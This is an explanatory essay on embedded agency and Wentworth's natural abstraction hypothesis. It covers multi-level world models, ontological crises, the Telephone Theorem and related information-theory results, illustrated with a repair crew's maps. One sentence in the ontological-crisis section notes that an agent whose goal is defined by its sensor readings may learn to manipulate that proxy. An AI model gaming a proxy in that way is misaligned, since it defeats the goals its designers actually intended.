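# Natural abstractions and multi-level world models for embedded agents

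## What does a small agent need from models at several levels?

An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on, and is smaller than that environment. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot or computer program that acts in the physical world. Such an agent cannot hold a complete copy of its environment, so it works from summaries, often several at once. For example, a crew repairing a city's water mains uses a street map to drive to the site and a pipe map to find where to dig. The maps leave out different details of the same city, and the crew has to use them together. A multi-level world model is a set of models of the same world at different levels of detail, with some way of relating them.

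*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, describes the difficulties of being such an agent. They first published it in 2018 as a hand-drawn sequence with a longer text, then as a paper in early 2019, and revised all versions in August 2020. One open problem they list is multi-level modeling, or how to have several models of one world at different levels of description and move well between them. In August 2019, John Wentworth replied that a theory of abstraction would resolve this problem and most others of embedded agency. Such a theory would describe summaries that discard information about a system but still answer some class of questions about it.

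### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant explain embeddedness through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no clean input and output channels, and she is smaller than her environment. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

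Theory covers Alexei fairly well, but nobody has an equally good theory of Emmy. The standard formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI holds a probability distribution over every computable environment, revises it with each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, and the theory describes rational behavior only by making the agent far larger than its world.

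An agent cannot hold an exact model of an environment that contains it. Such a model would include the agent in every detail, and that part alone would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The repair crew's map would have the same problem if it recorded every detail of the city, because it would have to show the van, the glove box, and the map inside the glove box with everything printed on it.

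This argument rules out less than it first seems to. A short rule might describe a very regular city, and Demski and Garrabrant grant that a small agent could know the true physics and initial conditions of its world. But it could work out only a rough version of their consequences. Whether the crew lacks the facts or the time to derive them, it needs models that give it answers before the street floods.

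An agent without an exact model also loses some of the guarantees of Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability and then shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predict well. Those guarantees usually assume realizability, which means that the true environment has a positive prior probability. One guarantee holds even without that assumption. If an agent gives a hypothesis a prior weight of 1/8, then over any run of observations it will never predict more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits worse in total than that hypothesis does. But the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and it may misjudge hidden variables and causal structure. This last problem matters a good deal to anyone who maps pipes, because good predictions about where water comes up do not ensure a correct picture of the hidden pipes.

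### Measuring what a summary keeps

Comparing models of different accuracy requires some measure of what each one loses, and information theory supplies it. A random variable is a quantity that takes one of several values, each with some probability. Let X be the state of a valve under Mill Street, which is open or shut with probability one half each. The entropy of X, in the definition that Bishop, in *Information Theory*, gives, is the average amount of information needed to specify its value:

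H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the valve this is 1 bit. A variable with eight equally likely states has an entropy of 3 bits. If the eight probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64, the entropy falls to 2 bits, because a sender can use short codes for common states and long ones for rare ones.

Now suppose that the crew's office keeps a log, Y, of the valve's state, and that the log is wrong 10% of the time whichever state the valve is in. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses a disk drive that flips one bit in ten as his example of the same arrangement. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the crew has read the log. After either entry there is a 10% chance that the valve is in the other state, so

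H(X|Y) = 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

The mutual information of X and Y is the reduction in uncertainty that the log brings about:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

A log that is right nine times in ten therefore carries only a little more than half of the information about the valve. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so seeing the valve gives the crew as much information about the log as reading the log gives them about the valve. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

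A related quantity measures the cost of a wrong model. If p is the true distribution and q is the one the agent uses, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

and gives the average number of extra bits the agent spends by coding for q in a world that follows p. A crew that believes the log errs 1% of the time, when the true rate is 10%, pays about 0.21 bits per entry. The opposite mistake, assuming 10% when the truth is 1%, costs about 0.10 bits, so the measure is not symmetric. A crew that believes the log never errs pays an infinite price, since it gave probability zero to something that happens. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence: the 0.53 bits above are also the cost of treating the log and the valve as unrelated.

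Suppose a second depot keeps its own log, Z, with the same error rate and independent mistakes. The two logs agree 82% of the time and share about 0.32 bits. Once the crew has dug down and looked at the valve, neither log provides any further information about the other, which means that Y and Z are conditionally independent given X. Until someone digs, X is a latent variable, a variable in a model that the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain the variables it does observe, called observables.

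A Bayesian network, or Bayes net, is a diagram for such structure. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, defines it as a graphical model that encodes probabilistic relationships among variables of interest. Here the diagram has an arrow from the valve to each log and none between the logs, and it stands for the formula

P(x, y, z) = P(x) P(y|x) P(z|x)

The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. For one valve and twenty logs, a full table of joint probabilities needs 2²¹ − 1 numbers, or about two million, while the Bayes net needs 41. A well-chosen latent variable can thus let a small agent hold a model that would otherwise be too big for it, provided that the independences implied by the diagram's missing arrows hold in the world.

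### Six demands on a multi-level model

Demski and Garrabrant imagine a small agent with several Bayes nets that describe the world with different degrees of accuracy. Limited processing power forces the agent to use the less accurate nets most of the time. The two remark that standard probabilistic reasoning does not account for this very well. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could keep a single distribution over every pipe, valve and paving stone. Its street-level model would be that same distribution with the details summed out, so the two levels could never disagree, and it would have no reason to prefer the coarser one. Surveyors draw real street maps independently of any model of the pipes, so the maps have their own errors.

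The agent must first decide when to use a more detailed model, a requirement that Demski and Garrabrant state explicitly. This decision depends on how much harm an error would do, as well as on how uncertain the agent is. Suppose the valve is listed as shut in the log, checking it takes the crew an hour, and digging onto a live main would mean fifty hours of cleaning up. The 10% chance of error then amounts to an expected loss of five hours, so the crew should check. If the damage took only five hours to clean up, the expected loss would be half an hour and checking would be a waste, although the uncertainty is 0.47 bits in both cases. The calculation also relies on the log's error rate, so an agent needs some idea of how inaccurate its simpler model is before it consults the more detailed one.

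The second demand, which Demski and Garrabrant also state, is translation between levels. The models divide the city differently, so "Mill Street between the bridge and the church" may correspond to stretches of two mains, one of which continues under a park that doesn't matter to drivers. In the discussion below *Embedded World-Models*, the forum version of this part of the work, one commenter pointed to Paul Davis's applied research on military models. Davis warned against freely combining detailed components, because their builders had designed them for particular purposes and left some assumptions unstated. Another commenter asked whether the problem should include pairs of models where neither is higher than the other, such as one that groups people into families and one that groups them into organizations. The two city maps are partly like this, since a street is not made of pipes.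 An account of translation that works only when one model strictly summarizes the other would exclude many of the models people use.

The third demand is to tell whether a disagreement revealed by translation is a harmless approximation or a contradiction that calls for revision. If the street map shows Mill Street as a straight line and the pipe map shows the main beneath it bending slightly, neither map needs correcting. If the pipe map shows a fire hydrant where the street map shows the middle of the river, at least one map is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe both possibilities and note that the fault may lie at either level, but they offer no test for telling them apart. Their passage can fairly safely be read as implying that an agent needs one. The size of the disagreement probably won't be enough to decide, because a two-meter error that makes no difference to a driver may send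 a digger through a gas line. The test therefore has to take into account which questions the agent wants to use each model to answer.

The fourth demand is to keep a high-level goal when the low level changes. The crew's task is to keep water running to the hospital. If the city replaces its iron mains with plastic ones along different routes, every line on the pipe map changes, but the crew still has the same task. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which is why people can keep their values while their knowledge of the low level shifts radically. Their observation is about people, and extending it to a requirement on any multi-level modeler is again an interpretation. In a footnote, they add that they would also like to say what happens to values when the high level shifts.

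An agent faces an ontological crisis when its improved world model no longer contains the things its goals refer to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent with a classical model of physics, whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the agent cannot evaluate its goal. Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. But the agent would then pursue a proxy that it may learn to manipulate.

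As a remedy, de Blanc proposed translating the goal. His procedure looks for probabilistic maps from the new model's states to the old model's and back, chosen so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible, as measured by a sum of KL divergences. He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the procedure matched the right end to the right end and split the new corridor's middle place about evenly between the two inner places of the old one, which preserved the goal. This is a favorable case, because the agent can see when it is standing at an end. If the goal had been the second place from the left, the same map would give full value to the second place of the new corridor and about half value to the third, and it is not clear that the agent's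 designers would want that.

One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* suggested a simpler policy of always keeping the model in which the values were first defined and adding new models alongside it. The crew would keep its street map, including the hospital, however often the pipes changed. This preserves the statement of the goal, but the crew must still work out from the new pipes whether water reaches the hospital, so the policy depends on translating between the models.

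Fifth, the model must include the agent itself, as Demski and Garrabrant state explicitly. The crew's van blocks the street it is parked in, and its repairs change what the pipe map should show while the crew is reading it. Leaving the crew off both maps would make them wrong where the crew works, but including it can lead to paradoxes of self-reference.

The sixth demand, that an agent with limited computation be able to use the method, goes beyond what Demski and Garrabrant ask. In their account limited computation creates the problem, but they do not require a solution to respect the same limits. They defend studying an intractable model to understand something that tractable systems share, and say that the answers they seek "don't need to run". They concede that the features that make a model intractable sometimes also make it too unlike the thing it should explain. The corridor procedure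 illustrates the gap between a method that aids understanding and one that a small agent can use, since de Blanc himself calls it ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies.

Commenters on *Embedded World-Models* argued over whether ideal theories help a bounded agent at all. One objected that such theories typically require the agent to search through all practical strategies and follow the best, which is not itself a practical strategy. Another replied that in chess, searching every line of play to the end is infeasible, but searching a few moves deep and scoring positions with a simple rule works decently. The objector responded that many different series converge on π, and how well one of them approximates it when cut off early depends on the series, not on π. Similarly, if the crew had a proof that a good translation between the two maps exists, it still would not know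 whether it could find that translation, or a usable approximation to it, in the time it has.

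## Why did Wentworth take abstraction to be the key to embedded agency?

John Wentworth is an independent researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He came to embedded agency from biology and finance, as he explained in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and deciding where to swim. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. But the biologists' models are equations for the cell's chemistry, which contain no goals or beliefs. Wentworth found no method for deriving the description in terms of goals from these equations.

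Wentworth found a similar puzzle in markets. According to the coherence theorems, a trader that nobody can drain of money must behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of a fixed utility function. Nobody can drain an ideal market either, yet it need not have a utility function. Suppose that the traders in a market together go from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one stock for the other depends on which traders grew richer along the way. The totals are therefore a poor summary of the market, because they omit how wealth is distributed among the traders, which affects later prices.

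### From a small map to a theory of abstraction

Wentworth made his case in August 2019 in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, where he said he wanted to explain his intuition, not to prove it. He started from the fact that an agent's map is smaller than the territory, so the map must leave information out unless the territory is unusually symmetrical.

His next premise is that a map is only worth making if it reliably answers some questions, or queries, about the territory. A street map omits potholes and building fronts, but someone can still get a good estimate of the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum by measuring between the two symbols and applying the scale. An embedded agent's world model therefore has to consist of abstractions, and a theory of such models has to explain which queries they can still answer after information is discarded.

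Most of the abstractions that interest Wentworth are inexact. For example, an engineer treats 0.01 and 0.02 volts on a wire as the same logical zero, but noise occasionally produces a wrong output. Wentworth regards exact rules such as n + n = 2n as the special case with no fuzziness. The only field he knew of that measured inexact abstraction was statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas from a few totals such as its energy and number of particles.

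This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that embedded agents use abstractions. Wentworth claims more broadly that once someone solves abstraction, solutions to the problems of embedded agency "will probably just drop out naturally." To support this, he goes through the other problems that Demski and Garrabrant had described. An agent choosing an action has to consider what would happen if it dropped an apple on a table, even if it won't drop it. It uses its map to answer, so the map must represent causes, and imagined changes on the map must correspond to changes in the territory. An agent that improves itself needs a map of how it makes maps, and an agent made of parts needs a computable way to recognize which parts have their own goals.

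Wentworth grants that some problems don't involve abstraction, such as an agent rewriting its code to run faster. His intuition is that these problems are usually easier. His argument therefore gives good reason to think that a theory of embedded agency needs a theory of abstraction, but much weaker reason to think that little work would remain once we had one.

On AXRP, Filan also suggested that even if an agent is an abstraction, people may be able to understand agents without a general theory of concepts. Wentworth agreed that this was possible. Physicists defined force and pressure precisely without such a theory, although he doubted that anyone could do the same for "water bottle" or "sunglasses." He even thought that agency was like force and pressure in this respect. But direct attempts to define it were going slowly, and he expected that studying abstraction first would be much faster.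 So by 2022 he was defending his choice mainly as a judgment about research strategy, and he said the strategy was already producing results.

### Six questions about maps

In 2019 Wentworth listed six questions that a theory of abstraction should answer before it deals with maps that contain themselves. He wrote that questions like these address multi-level models, ontological crises, and agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. The table gives one interpretation of how the six questions match the needs of a multi-level modeler.

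| Wentworth's question | What an answer would give a multi-level modeler |
|---|---|
| Given how someone made a map, which queries can it reliably answer? | A way to tell when the simpler map is good enough, and which of its errors are harmless |
| How do queries about the territory translate into queries on the map, and back? | Translation between levels |
| Which classes of queries can a map much smaller than the territory answer? | Grounds for expecting useful simple models to exist |
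| Given a territory and a class of queries, which map discards the most while still answering them? | A way to build the simpler models |
| Given a map and the queries it answers, which territories might it represent? | A way to check whether a high-level goal still makes sense after the low-level picture changes |
| How can someone use several maps together consistently when they support different queries? | Translation between levels, and a test for contradictions |

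Wentworth illustrates the last question with a construction project that needs both a water-main map and a street map to find where to dig. The repair crew is in the same situation, and the question covers most of what Demski and Garrabrant asked for. Wentworth does not say what using the maps consistently would require.

The list leaves out some of the crew's needs. For instance, whether to check a more detailed map depends on the stakes as well as on the simpler map's reliability. The list also omits the agent's place in its own model and the limits on its computing power. Wentworth treats these last two as further requirements, to address once there is a theory of ordinary maps.

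### Single decisions or learning over time

In the comments, Abram Demski and Wentworth disagreed about which kind of agent to study first. Wentworth pictured the universe as a giant circuit and an embedded agent as a finite piece of that circuit that takes in information, calculates for a while and outputs one decision. A crew that reads its maps and picks a place to dig is an agent in this sense, regardless of what it does the next day. Demski thought of an agent as something that continues and learns, more like a flow through a fluid.

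Demski's central reason was that nobody can expect a bounded agent to get any particular decision right. It has not worked out all the consequences of what it knows, and it may not have learned how to act in the situation it faces. A theory can only require that such an agent improve over time. His model was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. These probabilities can break the usual rules of probability at any given moment, but they gradually come closer to following them.

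He also complained that theories of single decisions take the agent's problem as given and don't explain how the agent came to face it. Similarly, equilibrium analysis in biology can identify the stable states of an evolving population, but not which of them the population is likely to reach. Robust delegation, the problem that worried him most, also extends over time, because it concerns whether an agent's goals survive when it hands its work to a successor. And since researchers had already spent so long on single decisions, he suspected that discoveries would be easier to make elsewhere.

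Wentworth conceded that the field would need a theory of learning agents, and said that Demski had largely convinced him of the importance of these issues. But he did not expect anyone to make significant progress on learning agents without first understanding single decisions. As an example, he noted that people recognized that cats pursue goals, and worked out some of those goals, long before anyone knew how cats evolved. A cat also has a short life and a limited capacity to learn, so a theory of what agents converge to in the long run may explain little about it.

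Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try, but he admitted that theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems, and that he had himself sometimes called single decisions the harder case. He encouraged Wentworth to keep going if he was making progress.

Several of the crew's needs fit Wentworth's picture well. For instance, translating a question between two finished maps involves no learning. But keeping a goal while one map replaces another happens over time, and Demski's objection has more force there. A theory of finished maps might show that the old and new maps both contain the hospital, but it would not describe how a crew should act when it is halfway through learning the new one.

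### From chosen queries to natural abstractions

Wentworth went ahead with the static approach. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund supported *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of 26 posts toward a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency. The opening post, *What is Abstraction?*, appeared in December 2019 and ties the project to multi-level models. An agent should have a notion of a table, the pieces that make it up and the atoms that make up the pieces. It should also be able to use predictions from one level at another, for example to judge from the material whether the table is safe to sit on.

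The post's first definition takes a detailed model M and a set of queries Q, and keeps exactly the information that bears on those queries. The smallest abstract model is then equivalent to a list of probabilities:

M* = { P(q | M) for every q in Q }

Suppose a district has twenty valves, each independently open or shut with probability 1/2. A complete description takes 20 bits. The hospital has water only if two particular valves are both open, which has probability 1/4. If the crew's only query is whether the hospital has water, the smallest map is a single yes or no, with an entropy of about 0.81 bits. The smallest map is also a single yes or no if the only query is whether the number of open valves is even, but its entropy is then 1 bit.

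The definition treats these two maps alike, although hardly anyone would want the second. Wentworth noticed that it can also be gamed by taking any object that carries a little information about the territory and choosing Q to be whatever that object reveals. For example, a parking receipt counts as a map of the city for queries about when one car was parked on Mill Street.

Wentworth addressed this by observing that some large sets of queries all require roughly the same information. Whether the hospital's taps run, whether its sprinklers would work and whether its boilers can refill all depend on the same 0.81 bits. Learning that the number of open valves is even doesn't help the crew answer any of these queries. Wentworth called an abstraction natural when its information is widely useful. He described natural abstractions as a property of the territory, since the detailed model determines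 which large classes of queries can be answered with a little information.

Commenters objected to this. One said that ideas are in the mind, and that different sets of ideas suit different observations. Another imagined two friends who want as many DNA strings as possible to turn into prime numbers when put through a standard scrambling function. This property is real and testable, and the concept is useful to the two friends. Wentworth replied that some compressed information is still relevant to a far wider range of goals. Writing DNA as a string of four symbols helps almost anyone who works with it, whereas the scrambled numbers help very few people.

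His reply makes naturalness a matter of degree, which seems right. It is also hard to call naturalness a property of the territory, because the M in the formula is a probability model that some agent has to hold. Two agents whose detailed models differ enough could find different summaries natural.

In early 2020, Wentworth settled on a general rule for which queries to count. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives the example of typing "4+3" into a computer. The exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit make no difference more than a few microns away, except through the numbers they represent. For each variable X, the modeler picks out which other variables are nearby, and a summary f(X) must keep everything about X that is relevant to the rest:

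P(far-away variables | X) = P(far-away variables | f(X))

The modeler no longer needs a list of queries but does have to decide what counts as near. Wentworth lets that vary with the application, so it may mean close in space, in time, or in a diagram of causes. This leaves less room for cheating than a free choice of queries, though local details sometimes matter far away. One commenter gave the example of row hammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of cells in a memory chip can disturb the charge in a neighboring row and flip bits there. A programmer who ignores the charges will then get the wrong numbers.

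### The hypothesis and its three parts

By 2021, Wentworth had turned his observation into the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold the information that is relevant far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
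- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the ones that people use in everyday thought and language.

Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions and convergence as a more mathematical one. He hopes for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions, with experiments to show what those theorems should be.

Any one of the claims could be false even if the others were true. The world might allow small summaries that most minds never learn, or many minds might converge on summaries that people do not use. On AXRP a year later, Wentworth put convergence first and ended with a separate claim that these abstractions mostly come from information relevant at a distance. Someone could therefore agree that minds converge but reject his explanation of why.

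Wentworth's evidence for abstractability is the success of science. Billions of things could influence the speed of a sled on a hill, including the phase of the moon, yet controlling about a dozen is enough to get a consistent speed. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he adds that something like this must be true pretty often for science to work the way it does. This is fair evidence about the systems scientists have managed to explain, but weaker evidence about most systems, because scientists make the most progress where short summaries work.

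Wentworth's evidence from human concepts is that babies can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting one-megabyte pictures into apples and everything else, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labeled pictures. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about what kinds of things get names. These expectations might reflect the structure of the world, as he believes, but they might also come from a bias that evolution gave humans and that other minds lack.

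Wentworth acknowledged in 2021 that the tools for testing the hypothesis did not exist. He planned to simulate realistic systems in detail, calculate what information is relevant far away, and check whether there is little of it and whether people recognize it. To test convergence, he planned to train models on simulated environments with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the models. He eventually hoped to build an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard form. He called this a thermometer for abstractions.

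In the 2022 interview he said he had decent theorems for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbors, but that the mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge. It also could not handle mathematical concepts such as a group, although a rule of algebra had been among his first examples of abstraction in 2019. He said that Scott Garrabrant and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had arrived at basically the same problem from very different directions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in the field.

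### Why the change matters for several maps

In 2019, Wentworth asked which map suits a given class of queries. If the choice of map depended only on the queries, two maps made for different queries might share no parts, and someone would have to work out a translation for every pair, or 45 translations for ten maps. But if the world favors certain summaries, mapmakers with different purposes should arrive at many of the same ones. The street map and the pipe map would both contain the hospital and the river, and the crew could use these shared features to translate between the maps.

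The same reasoning applies to goals. The crew's task refers to a hospital, and if "hospital" is a natural abstraction, a better model of the pipes, or of the atoms in the pipes, should still include it. Wentworth is interested in the hypothesis largely for a similar reason. People care about trees and other people rather than quantum states, so if an AI system learned the same summaries people use, its model would represent the things human values refer to.

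However, this help depends on the hypothesis being true. It may be false, or true of gases and gears but not of families and firms, whereas the 2019 argument needed little more than the premise that a map is smaller than its territory. Maps that share concepts can also still disagree. If both of the crew's maps show the hospital, but on opposite sides of the river, the hypothesis doesn't help the crew decide which map to correct.

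## What information survives at a distance?

The street map and the pipe map will share features such as the hospital only if the world favors some summaries over others. Wentworth's explanation of why it might do so begins with noise. Anything that affects a distant place has to pass through everything in between, and most details are lost along the way. He formalized this idea in 2021 in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The last player usually hears a garbled message, although its length is often preserved.

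### A message copied down a line

Suppose the crew's log passes through a row of city offices, where each clerk copies the previous clerk's version. Each entry has two parts. A stamp shows whether the valve is north or south of the river, and every clerk copies it correctly. A handwritten note shows whether the valve is open or shut, and each clerk has a 10% chance of reversing it. All four combinations are equally likely in the original entry, so it holds 2 bits of information.

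Suppose a note records a single bit, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of flipping it. After one copy, the note is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1. The difference between these probabilities is 0.8, and each further copy multiplies it by 0.8, so after n copies the note is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Copies made | Chance that the note is wrong | Bits the note carries about the original note | Bits the stamp carries about the original stamp |
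|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.0001 | 1 |

A crew at the tenth office would do almost as well by tossing a coin as by reading the note, but it can still rely on the stamp.

The Telephone Theorem extends this to any sequence of variables M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on in which each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Such a sequence is a Markov chain. The proof starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. No clerk can restore information about the original that was missing from the copy on his desk, so

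I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ)

The mutual information with the start can therefore only fall or stay the same. It also can't go below zero, so if it is finite to begin with, it must approach some limit. Close to that limit, each step loses almost nothing:

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) → 0

The middle expression is the information that copy n would still give about the original to someone who had already read copy n+1. When it reaches zero, the two copies support exactly the same conclusions. Let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for the probabilities that a reader of copy n should assign to each possible original. Then

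fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

Wentworth calls an equation like this a deterministic constraint. Any information that survives indefinitely must be carried by some quantity that has the same value at neighboring links of the chain. At the tenth office, a reader is certain about the side of the river and gives odds of about 55 to 45 on the valve. Farther along, the odds approach 50 to 50, and only the stamp is still informative.

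Wentworth's proof handles the case in which the loss stops completely, but in the clerks' row the loss only gets smaller and smaller. *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's program, fills this gap by proving rigorously that the reader's probabilities converge. The proof covers discrete variables and continuous ones that have a probability density.

In physical systems, the links of the chain are Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that screen off everything inside them from everything outside. For example, a toaster warms a thermometer across the room only through the layers of air between them, and each layer passes information to the next. The layers can also be moments in time, such as successive snapshots of a box of gas. Wentworth argues that collisions soon scramble the details of the molecules' motion. The energy, the volume and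 the number of molecules stay fixed, and these are the quantities physicists use to describe a gas.

The constraint needs to hold exactly only in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and continues, with a random error of about a centimeter in every cut. No piece exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the average length tends to change less with each generation because more independent errors cancel out. Between the tenth and eleventh generations, it typically changes by about 0.02 centimeters. However long the process continues, the average remains about as accurate as a single measurement of the original string. Wentworth suspects, but has not proved, that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit involves this kind of averaging.

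A reviewer of the post called its mathematics "pretty tautological," which is a fair description of the proof. The probabilities someone should assign after seeing a copy always contain all the relevant information in it, and a quantity that can't fall below zero has to stop falling. Still, the result gives modelers something definite to look for, namely quantities that stay constant. Searching for these is usually easier than calculating how every distant variable depends on every nearby one.

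The reviewer's more serious complaint was that the theorem fixes the original message and moves the reader farther away. The mapmaking crew has the opposite problem, because it wants to know which details of Mill Street matter to people in many distant places. The theorem doesn't show whether each of those places needs a different summary.

### The form of a small summary

Wentworth also asked how a modeler could write down the probabilities in a large system without an impossibly large table. He turned to the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics.

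Suppose the crew takes 10,000 pressure readings that follow a bell curve and wants to estimate the curve's mean and variance. It can throw away the individual readings if it keeps their sum and the sum of their squares. Statisticians call a summary like this a sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything in the data that bears on the unknown parameters, written θ. In most families of distributions, the sufficient statistic grows with the number of readings. The theorem shows that, for independent readings from the same distribution, it can stay at a fixed size only if the distribution has the form

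P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp(f(θ) · Σ g(xᵢ)) · Π h(xᵢ)

Here g extracts a few features from each reading, and f(θ) weights their totals across readings. The factor h does not depend on θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For the bell curve, the features are x and x². Distributions of this form make up the exponential family, which includes the standard distributions of statistical mechanics.

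The theorem needs some technical conditions, as commenters on Wentworth's work pointed out. The range of possible readings must not depend on θ. This excludes the case where readings are spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum, in which the largest reading is a sufficient statistic but the distribution isn't in the exponential family. The summary must also be a reasonably smooth function of the data. Otherwise someone could interleave the digits of 10,000 readings into one very long number and call it a one-dimensional summary.

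In 2021 Wentworth generalized the theorem to variables that need not be independent or identically distributed, as long as they form a sparse Bayes net, in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarize everything the variables reveal about θ, and each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, then fewer than k²D variables can depart from the exponential form. With D = 10 and k = 6, that is fewer than 360 variables, even in a system of a million.

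The proof takes logarithms, which turn the product of probabilities into a sum of terms that each involve only a few neighboring variables. If D numbers have to summarize the whole sum, nearly all of the terms must combine by addition of D features.

This result extends the Telephone Theorem. If the summary is small, a modeler can replace a vast table with a short list of features and their weights. But the result assumes that the summary is small, and its proof does not help to show this.

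Wentworth also hoped to substitute the natural abstraction for θ and show that the details of the world follow the exponential form once the abstraction is known. That would have given him a standard way to write down abstractions. He later told Lang, Chan and Jenner that his proof was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance the claim itself was false.

### Redundancy in place of a chosen direction

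In February 2022, Wentworth returned to the problem from a different starting point. He suggested that a gear's rotation speed is a good abstraction because someone can work it out from any small patch of the metal and use it to predict the motion of any other patch. Unlike the jiggling of a single atom, the speed is redundant, meaning that many parts of the gear carry information about it.

To make this precise, he imagined forgetting one variable at a time and redrawing it from its probability distribution given all the others, a procedure called Gibbs sampling. After many rounds, the only information left about the original values is what the other variables could always restore.

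Suppose the crew's first log of the valve on Mill Street is always right. If we forget the valve's state, we can redraw it correctly from the log, and we can redraw the log from the valve in the same way. But if the log is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing a mismatch. This is the same process as the clerks' copying, and after ten redraws only 0.008 bits of information about the original log entry remain.

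Information is lost more slowly when many variables carry it. Wentworth considers N independent measurements of a stick, each with a typical error of σ. He repeatedly resamples the stick's length from the measurements, then the measurements from the length. After T rounds, the length has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). With a million measurements and a hundred rounds, the drift is about 0.014σ, so the length effectively survives. With a hundred measurements and ten thousand rounds, the drift is about 14σ and nothing useful is left. In any finite noisy system the information eventually disappears, so the results that follow assume infinitely many variables. They also depend on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds grows faster.

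Wentworth made two claims about this process. One was that interactions stay local: if pieces of metal affect only their neighbors, the same is true of their remaining vibrations once someone knows the information that survives resampling. The other was that this surviving information, written F, accounts for every connection at long range. For any infinite sequence of nested, non-overlapping Markov blankets B₁, B₂ and so on,

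I(B₁; Bₙ | F) → 0

This would answer the complaint about the fixed original, because one summary would work in every direction. In the Telephone Theorem, the summary depends on the chain of Markov blankets the modeler chooses, so an observer to the north might need different information from an observer to the south.

The proofs are much less secure than the proof of the Telephone Theorem. Wentworth said he was aiming for the rigor of physics and expected subtle errors in his handling of infinite limits. Lang, Chan and Jenner report that he later considered his proof about locality incorrect, and his argument for the single summary had relied on it. They sketch another way to show that F contains the Telephone Theorem's summaries, but are not sure it can be made into a proof.

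Lang, Chan and Jenner also found that redundancy depends on how the modeler divides the world into variables. Suppose the pressures at the two ends of a main follow a joint bell curve, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Each pressure then provides about 0.74 bits of information about the other. If an engineer instead records the average pressure and the difference between the ends, these two numbers describe the same states but are independent, so they share no information. Physicists use both kinds of description. Wentworth's approach therefore needs a reason to prefer some variables over others, and Lang, Chan and Jenner did not think anyone had a good theory of this.

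### Finite distances

Real agents never deal with infinite distances. Lang, Chan and Jenner point out that a gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but that this detail is lost in another galaxy. They think most interesting abstractions are like this. If so, a theorem about what survives at infinite distance may leave out the information an agent needs.

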